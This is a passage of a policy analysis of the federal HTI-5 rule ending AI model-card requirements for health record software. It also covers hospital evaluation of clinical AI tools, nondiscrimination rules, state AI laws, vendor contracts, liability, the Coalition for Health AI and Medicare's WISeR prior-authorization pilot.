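HHS became more confident that lower barriers to entry would increase competition, writing that they "may" do so in the proposed rule and that they "will" in the final rule.

This argument is partly sound. A usability test of nine functions costs about as much for a product with five customers as for one with 500, so it burdens the smaller company more. HHS also found that developers were leaving. It counted 336 that had submitted field-testing plans for 2025, 93 fewer than it had estimated in its 2020 rule. Compliance costs may have driven some developers out, but companies also merge and fail for other reasons.

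The case for deregulation is harder to make in the hospital market. The 2022 study that Tahir cited found that Epic and Oracle Health together held more than 70% of that market. Yet 444 developers had certified products in May 2025, and 183 had met the decision support criterion, which covers model cards. Many of these companies sell to clinics or certify only part of a record system. Still, plenty of companies can get certified without winning many hospitals from Epic.

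Switching costs probably explain more. A hospital that changes its record system has to move years of patient data, rebuild its order lists and retrain thousands of people while still treating patients. Network effects matter too. A hospital that uses the same system as its neighbors can exchange records with them more easily, and its new nurses may already know the software. Cheaper certification changes neither of these, so it is more likely to help in markets where customers can switch more easily, such as small clinics and specialized products.

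Public statements from small developers that certification kept them out are hard to find. The complaints in HHS's cost analysis came largely from developers already in the program. This is weak evidence against HHS's case, since developers who gave up on a product in 2023 had little reason to write to ONC about it, but HHS could have looked for them.

HHS put off its changes to the information blocking rules, Landi reported, though these might have done more for competition. HHS wanted to stop companies from relying on one of the exceptions if they offered contracts that were not at market rates or had unconscionable terms, and to make clear that access to records includes access by autonomous AI systems. A startup whose product needs data from Epic would probably value those changes more than a cheaper certificate.

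Ending the model cards may even help the largest companies compete with startups that sell tools directly to hospitals, because those startups never had to provide cards and now lose that small advantage.

### Who in the industry supports it

The EHR Association expects several of the certification changes to help both developers and the providers who use their products. Its members are already in the market and would have little reason to welcome new rivals, so their support suggests that they expect the changes to ease their regulatory burden more than to increase competition.

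Abridge, which called the proposal a necessary modernization, has different interests. Its AI scribe ordinarily didn't need a model card, so the company gains little directly from ending the requirement. But it does benefit from a government that wants hospitals to adopt AI quickly, and it would also benefit from easier access to other companies' record systems.

HHS officials have also opposed a plan by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the Mayo Clinic, for the private sector to vet AI tools, according to a POLITICO report relayed by HealthLeaders in October 2025. Critics such as the venture capital firm a16z argued that this would let big companies control who enters the market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. The worry is reasonable, although a16z invests in startups and so has a stake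 in the outcome.

### The wider push for AI

HTI-5 is a small part of the administration's campaign for AI in healthcare. In July 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) announced that companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI had committed to help build a new system for sharing health data, according to CMS's *White House, Tech Leaders Commit to Create Patient-Centric Healthcare Ecosystem* (2025). Within six months, more than 600 organizations had joined the voluntary pledge, Fierce Healthcare reported.

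HHS published its AI strategy on 4 December 2025, less than three weeks before it announced HTI-5. Swenson (2025), in *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. turns to AI to make America healthy again*, described it as a 20-page plan that called for a "try-first" culture among staff. Its five parts included the use of AI in patient care and a governance structure to manage risk. HHS had 271 AI projects active or planned in the 2024 financial year and expected 70% more in 2025. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Swenson that HHS promised stronger risk management in the plan but did not explain in detail how it would achieve it.

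The same month, HHS asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care through regulation, payment and research. At the June 2026 event, HHS official Arman Sharma said that respondents mainly wanted coordination among HHS agencies, help with putting AI into practice and governing it, and better ways to evaluate it. Olsen (2026) reported the same three requests in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*.

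The request for help with evaluation is awkward for HHS. Sharma said that people look to government to signal which clinical products are good or bad, and that only trust would lead to "responsible, but also effective adoption". Four months later, HHS ended the requirement for cards that gave hospitals information about AI tools. HHS could fairly reply that the cards were a poor answer to this request, since hospitals couldn't use them to rank products. But having less information from the vendor won't make it easier for a hospital to judge a sepsis alert.

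It is also unclear whether certification held adoption back. Hospitals were installing AI scribes quickly, with no federal rule on what the scribes wrote. HHS could cite that as proof that lightly regulated tools spread faster. But Epic's original sepsis model also spread fast, so quick adoption doesn't show that a tool works.

Medicare payment may have a larger effect than HTI-5. By September 2026, clinical AI had become a top strategic priority for CMS, according to *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (Landi, 2026). That month CMS publicly launched an initiative that lets health apps bill Medicare for AI services, such as tracking data from wearable devices. A developer deciding whether to build such a product will probably care more about getting paid than about a few hundred hours of compliance work.

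Officials have openly favored speed. Fierce Healthcare's *'Faster is better' for AI, HHS' Jim O'Neill says* also reported CMS adviser Amy Gleason's view that government should set guardrails, build the basic infrastructure and then get out of the way. Few people in the industry would object, but this leaves open which guardrails to set.

### The Slack workspace

On 9 October 2026, KFF Health News reported that officials and technology companies had spent more than a year talking in a government-run workspace on Slack, a messaging service. CBS News also published the investigation as *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials* (2026). The reporters, including Tahir, reviewed thousands of messages along with meeting transcripts and video recordings.

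Gleason welcomed the first participants in August 2025. The group grew to include representatives of Palantir, an AI company; the maker of the Oura ring; and 8VC, a venture capital firm associated with Kennedy's son Finn. In February 2026, a CMS adviser used the workspace to invite companies to an FDA listening session on AI products that talk with patients. The adviser called the session a chance to "help FDA shape future guidance". At least 35 industry organizations attended, but the FDA did not list the session on its public calendar or invite the public.

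Legal experts told KFF Health News that the workspace resembles a federal advisory committee, which would have to operate in public. CMS declined to answer several questions, including one about legality. Gleason, by then chief product officer of a new CMS technology office, called the wider program "an open, voluntary technical collaboration" and said CMS would keep working with patients, providers and companies. The FDA did not respond. CMS officials had mentioned the workspace at industry conferences, so it was not entirely secret.

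Regulators need to hear from the companies that build these products, because nobody else knows as much about how they work. But in a private session, doctors, patients and independent researchers can't correct what the companies say. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told KFF Health News that some of the tools "just aren't ready for primetime" and that doctors don't have enough data about them.

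The session was about chatbots for patients, which HTI-5 does not regulate, so it isn't evidence that companies wrote that rule in private.

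## Who checks AI tools after the federal requirements end

From 28 December 2026, the certification program will no longer require a developer to tell a hospital what data its sepsis alert was trained on or how often the alert is right. Most of the checking then falls to the hospital. A civil rights rule, its own contracts and the risk of a lawsuit give it reasons to check. States and private organizations add some pressure, though much of it concerns other products, such as therapy chatbots.

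### The federal nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive money from HHS, including nearly every hospital. In 2024 HHS applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools" in a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210. The term covers sepsis models, kidney function formulas and even paper flowcharts.

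*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to providers and insurers, sets out three duties. Since July 2024, they have been barred from discriminating through AI tools. Since 1 May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input.

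One of the office's examples is an equation that estimates how well a patient's kidneys work. A widely used 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. American adults can generally start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate is 20 or below. A patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but if the clinician selected "Black", the estimate would rise to 20.9 (18 × 1.159) and the patient would no longer qualify. A hospital can fix this by switching to a newer equation that leaves out race.

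That was easy because anyone can read the formula. A hospital usually can't read a commercial sepsis model, and the model card was the one document that had to list which of nine demographic and social variables the tool used. Without it, staff have to ask the vendor or search published studies, as the civil rights office suggests. The office also suggests favoring vendors that answer. If a vendor won't answer, staff can test the tool before it goes live, for example by changing a patient's recorded race to see whether the score changes. But they need a test copy of the software and someone who knows how to use it.

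Even a well-run test can miss discrimination. In its comments on HTI-5, the California Department of Justice (2026) cited a study that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. The study examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers were using to pick patients for extra help with complex conditions. The algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients, so they got lower scores. Race was not an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. The duty to examine tools with risky inputs wouldn't have applied. The general ban would have applied, but only after somebody noticed the problem by comparing how sick Black and white patients with the same score were.

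The rule's reach beyond clinical tools is also unclear. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that HHS limited the rule to tools related to clinical decision-making. The California letter describes a model at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book those slots. It double-booked poor and marginalized patients more often. A hospital could argue that scheduling is not a clinical decision, although the civil rights office lists healthcare operations and resource allocation among the uses it has in mind. It is similarly unclear whether the rule covers an AI scribe that writes worse notes for patients with accents.

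The Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule case by case, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. It expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. It may also consider what information was available and whether the developer had warned the hospital about possible discrimination. This gives hospitals a reason to avoid learning about their tools, because a hospital that never learned what went into a model may have a better excuse than one that read the model card and did nothing. But the office would probably not accept deliberate ignorance, since it also looks at whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools.

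McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that the hospital's duty is separate from any duty of the developer, and that HHS declined to make developers share liability. The rule therefore doesn't require developers, who have the data, to share it with hospitals.

The 2024 nondiscrimination rule seems to have remained formally in force into late 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts that treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination, but left the duties on race, age and disability in place. A year later ONC cited the rule as one reason hospitals could do without model cards.

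It is more doubtful that anyone will enforce the rule against biased algorithms. The civil rights office sent its letter on 10 January 2025, ten days before President Trump took office. Ahead of the May deadline, the American College of Radiology told its members that HHS's intentions had become less clear, because priorities were changing, the department was reorganizing and several compliance resources had disappeared from its website. ONC's argument would be stronger if HHS had said it planned to enforce the rule.

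### Four state laws

Horowitz (2026), in *States are writing their own playbook*, reported in December that states were setting different rules for chatbots, scribes and mental health while federal policy remained unsettled. These four laws, all passed in 2025, give an idea of the range:

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | Clinicians who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | Tell patients, and review every record the AI creates | Attorney general and licensing agencies |
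| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Therapists, and anyone offering therapy | Keep therapy in human hands; get written consent before AI records or transcribes a session | Professional licensing department, with fines of up to $10,000 |
| Utah House Bill 452 | Companies that supply mental health chatbots | Tell users they are talking to AI, and obey limits on advertising and the sale of users' data | Consumer protection division, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
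| Arizona House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026 | Health insurers | Have a medical director personally review a denial based on medical necessity | State insurance regulator |

None of these laws requires a vendor to tell a hospital how accurate a sepsis alert is. The Texas law comes closest to addressing the problem of unread AI notes, because it makes review a legal duty. But it covers clinicians who use AI for diagnostic purposes, so it may not apply to an AI scribe that only writes down what people said. It also can't ensure that the review is careful, since a doctor who scrolls to the bottom and signs has arguably reviewed the record.

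Illinois has the most extensive rules on AI scribes, at least in therapy. A therapist there may use AI to prepare notes if the client agrees in writing, but may not let it detect emotions or mental states. That would probably rule out the obvious technical answer to Boyer's complaint, a scribe that listens for the rapid speech of mania. Legislators were reasonably worried about software acting as a therapist, but the ban could also block a tool that helps a human therapist keep better notes.

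Utah chose to require disclosure for mental health chatbots, while Illinois chose prohibition. Utah also gives a company a legal defense if the company has adopted a safety policy and kept records on matters such as its training data and its efforts to keep the chatbot accurate and safe. This documentation resembles a model card, but the company writes it to protect itself in court rather than to inform a buyer.

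The Arizona law bars the medical director from relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Federal rules already set a similar requirement for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternatives to traditional Medicare. According to Holland & Knight's *Federal AI Legislation and Regulation*, those plans must judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, and a health professional must make the final decision on a request for prior approval. These rules are fairly easy to obey on paper, because a medical director who agrees with the software 300 times a day could still claim to have exercised independent judgment each time.

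### Old laws against false advertising

States can sometimes use existing laws to police AI tools. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital patients' conditions. The company had advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was misleading. Pieces denied wrongdoing. The California Department of Justice cited the settlement as evidence that hospitals can't simply rely on what vendors tell them.

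A hospital would have had great trouble checking that number. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. To confirm a rate below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would take 68 years to produce that many.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against false claims about AI products. In September 2024 it announced cases against five companies over deceptive marketing of AI, but Holland & Knight reports no FTC action so far over the use of AI in healthcare itself. Laws like these work best when a vendor has published a specific false figure, so they are much less of a threat to vendors that publish no accuracy figures.

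### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is also loosening rules. A state AI office can waive some requirements for a company while the company tests a product under supervision. In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, an AI company, that lets its software renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor deciding on each one. The list excludes riskier drugs such as opioid painkillers. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software works alone. Another pilot lets AI issue new prescriptions.

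There is a decent case for starting with renewals, because people run out of blood pressure pills when they can't get an appointment, and missed doses do harm too. The staged approach also produces evidence, which Epic's customers lacked when they first switched on its sepsis model.

However, 250 checks are not many for software that might later handle thousands of renewals. If the physicians found no dangerous error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the same rule of thumb. The pilots would be more convincing if physicians kept checking a random sample afterward and Utah published the results. A state can't waive federal law, so the FDA could still decide that software like this is a medical device.

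### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to restrict funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration has to win a lawsuit, find valid authority in an existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new one.

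Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill to limit state regulation of AI. Two days later the White House published a framework that called for a single national standard but left states some authority over fraud, child protection and consumer safeguards. According to Holland & Knight, the framework would rely on existing agencies and create no new AI regulator.

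In December 2026, Horowitz found that states were still moving ahead with their own rules. National vendors can fairly complain that a company selling AI scribes in 50 states may need different consent forms and notices in each. But replacing state rules with a national standard would help patients only if the standard included meaningful protections. HHS has just removed the main federal disclosure requirement for predictive tools in medical records, so a law that overrode state rules now could leave very few requirements in place.

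### From purchase request to monitoring

State laws mostly don't help a hospital that is choosing a predictive tool, so its purchasing process matters more. Suppose a hospital wants a new sepsis alert. A careful one might go about it like this:

1. **Request.** An emergency doctor asks for the alert. The hospital's AI committee writes down which patients it is for and what a nurse should do when it goes off. If staff already treat most sepsis promptly, the committee may decide that the hospital doesn't need it.
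2. **Questions.** The committee sends the vendor the 31 items from the old model card. It adds some that the card lacked, such as sensitivity and specificity at the recommended threshold and the definition of sepsis used in training.
3. **Local test.** Staff run the model silently on current patients and compare its alerts with what happened to them.
4. **Contract.** The hospital's lawyers turn the vendor's answers into promises.
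5. **Launch and monitoring.** Someone tracks missed cases, false alarms and changes over time, and has the authority to switch the alert off.

Nonalgorithmic recommends the fourth step in particular. The essay's advice is to require the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and to require them again with every update of the model. The terms might look like this:

| On the model card | Possible contract term |
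|---|---|
| Intended patients and known risks | The vendor confirms in writing that the tool suits the hospital's own units and age groups |
| Demographic variables used | The vendor lists every input, which also helps with Section 1557 |
| Tests on outside data | The vendor supplies the full reports or states that none exist |
| Accuracy | The hospital may cancel without penalty if local sensitivity falls below an agreed level |
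| Updates | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new version, with new test results |

A contract can be better than the federal requirement was. It can set a minimum for accuracy, which ONC never did, and it can cover an AI scribe or a tool from an outside company as easily as one built into the record system. If the vendor breaks the contract, the hospital can also sue instead of waiting for ONC to act.

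The drawback is that every hospital has to negotiate separately, and the answers may stay secret. Even a very large buyer can end up with results nobody else can use, as the Veterans Health Administration did when it compared AI scribes.

Nonalgorithmic also urges hospitals to keep records of their own reviews, including which alerts staff overrode, which outputs they reversed and how long each review took. Keeping these records would cost much less than a formal study, and a hospital would learn from them fairly quickly if nurses had started to dismiss every sepsis alert within two seconds.

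### How many hospitals test their tools

In August 2022 the California attorney general asked hospitals how they dealt with bias in the decision tools they bought. Many relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, according to the California Department of Justice. Hospitals generally knew little about how the models were built because vendors treated important facts as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but reported no internal check on whether this made the results fairer. The inquiry began before model cards existed, so it gives some idea of what hospitals may return to.

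National figures are a bit more encouraging. Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of about 2,400 hospitals in *Health Affairs* and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% got models from the developer of their record system, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. So about a quarter of all hospitals were using predictive models without having checked their accuracy locally.

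ONC later reported higher figures for 2024, when about four in five hospitals using AI tools said they had evaluated them for accuracy. The improvement may be real, but the figures are self-reported, and hospitals may differ in what they count as an evaluation, from a three-month silent trial to a vendor's slide presentation.

Many hospitals say they evaluate their AI tools, so there was an audience for the information in the model cards, which HHS claims nobody used. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, found similar interest when it surveyed its members in March 2025. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But members of a group that promotes responsible AI were likely to say so, and they may value the information without reading it.

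### Why small hospitals are worse off

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test AI tools locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. Testing requires analysts, and an independent rural hospital may have none.

Larger hospital systems also have more bargaining power. A system with 40 hospitals can refuse to sign unless the vendor agrees to give 30 days' notice of updates. If a 25-bed hospital makes the same demand, the vendor can insist on its standard contract. The small hospital may also get its record system through a larger neighbor, in which case it doesn't negotiate with the vendor at all.

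Money wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a small hospital has too few patients to test on. Suppose it admits 1,000 people a year and 2% of them, or 20 people, have sepsis. If the alert catches 12, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could be from about 36% to 81%. After a year of testing, the hospital still couldn't tell a poor model from a good one. A test with as many sepsis cases as the Michigan study, 2,552, would estimate sensitivity to within two percentage points.

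Small hospitals therefore rely more than large ones on tests done by others, and the model card was one of the few ways to find out whether such tests existed. Small hospitals could pool their data, buy through a group that negotiates for all of them, or ask a nearby teaching hospital to share its results. HHS could help at modest cost by publishing standard contract terms, which would give rural hospitals a better starting point than the vendor's draft.

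### Who is liable when the software is wrong

A patient who is harmed will probably sue the clinician and the hospital first. Under ordinary malpractice law, the patient has to show that the clinician was less careful than a competent colleague would have been and that this caused the injury. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be at fault itself, for instance if it kept using a tool it knew was faulty.

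An AI scribe might leave a penicillin allergy out of a note that the doctor then signs. If another doctor relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, the patient could have a severe reaction. It would be hard to blame the software, because the first doctor heard about the allergy and could have added it before signing. The second doctor may have been reasonable to trust a colleague's note. A recording of the visit could show what the patient said, but only if the vendor or the hospital still has it.

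Doctors can face legal trouble whether they follow an alert or dismiss it. Courts expect professional judgment, so a doctor who follows a bad recommendation can't simply blame the computer. Dismissing a correct warning may look careless in hindsight, even if roughly seven out of eight patients flagged by the same alert did not have sepsis. A jury will hear about the patient who died but may not hear much about the false alarms that led staff to ignore the alert.

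Suing the vendor is harder. Courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. The vendor will also argue that a trained professional stood between its software and the patient. Its contract with the hospital may cap what it owes or require the hospital to cover its losses. These clauses deserve as much attention in a negotiation as the accuracy figures, because a vendor that bears no loss when its tool fails has less reason to fix it.

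Much of this is prediction, because courts have decided few cases about modern clinical AI. The end of model cards could also affect such cases. If a card warned against using a tool on children and a hospital used it on them anyway, an injured child's lawyer would have strong evidence. Without the card, the lawyer may find it harder to show what the hospital knew. The hospital would also find it harder to show that the vendor had misled it.

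### The Coalition for Health AI and the "cartel" charge

Private organizations could do some of this work for many hospitals at once. CHAI is the most prominent. It has about 3,000 members and has certified two "assurance labs" to test AI products, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. It also publishes its own model card, and the California Department of Justice reports that 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, have used it.

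Jim O'Neill, then HHS deputy secretary, told Politico in 2025 that CHAI could become a "cartel". He worried that startups would feel they had to join to compete, although the group has no legal authority. "They don't speak for us," O'Neill said. He later said he wanted to correct the impression that CHAI was a regulator. Brian Anderson, who leads CHAI, replied that its work was voluntary and meant to inform policy, not to replace regulation.

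The charge overstates what CHAI has done, since a vendor can sell a sepsis alert without ever contacting the group. But O'Neill had identified a real risk. If most large hospitals began to require a CHAI test report before considering a product, Microsoft could easily pay for the test, while a company with six employees might not be able to afford it. Some of the people who designed the test would also work for that company's competitors.

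The partnership between CHAI and the Joint Commission makes this more plausible. The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, which can use its accreditation to show Medicare that they meet federal standards. In September 2025 the two organizations published voluntary guidance that asks hospitals to set up AI governance, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality, report safety problems confidentially and train staff. If the Joint Commission made the guidance a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have little choice but to follow it, and they would pass the demands on to vendors.

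For now, the private guidance is weak because hospitals don't have to follow it and lose nothing by ignoring it. HHS has criticized that guidance while removing its own requirement, which is consistent if it believes hospitals can judge AI tools for themselves. That position is harder to defend for a rural hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year, which has little data for judging a sepsis tool.

### What federal monitoring found in Medicare's AI pilot

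HHS does monitor AI vendors in one program, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in six states on 1 January 2026. Doctors there need advance approval from Medicare for 13 services, such as steroid injections in the spine. Six private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a human clinician must review every denial.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March for the program's records. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) released more than 800 pages of them on 27 October. They include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months, as *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reported. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days,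 although the limit was three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters at all. CMS questioned the pattern of denials in Washington State. In Ohio, the contractor's website was not working by 5 February, a deadline CMS had already extended, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. But in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone took four to eight weeks, whereas patients previously had the procedure within about two weeks.

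Nonalgorithmic mentions, alongside the October records, that AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that 84% were approved after human review, but these widely quoted figures are older than the October release. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) cited them in March, from the *Washington Post*. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes them as approvals on first submission and after a physician's review at Cohere Health, the Texas contractor.

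If both percentages refer to the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that were not approved at first, or 58%. That figure may not measure the AI's errors, because software that sends every doubtful case to a physician would produce the same numbers while working as intended, and some requests may have lacked a document. EFF's comparison with Medicare Advantage, where plans approve more than 92% of requests, is not quite fair because CMS chose the WISeR services on the grounds that doctors may overuse them.

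The way CMS pays the contractors is a more solid reason for concern. According to the complaint, they can earn up to 20% of the savings from requests they deny. On a $5,000 procedure, that would be $1,000. They lose the money if the patient wins on appeal, but many patients never appeal. EFF (2026) found in records released in September that CMS cuts the pay of companies with poor quality scores by only 5% to 10%. A careless denial of the $5,000 procedure could therefore still earn the company $900.

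Through its checks, CMS found late letters and an unfinished website within weeks and demanded fixes. The agency did not announce this, and the public learned of it only because EFF went to court. EFF had also asked for any tests of the companies' AI for accuracy, bias and hallucinations. After the September release, EFF wrote that important questions about those systems remained unanswered.
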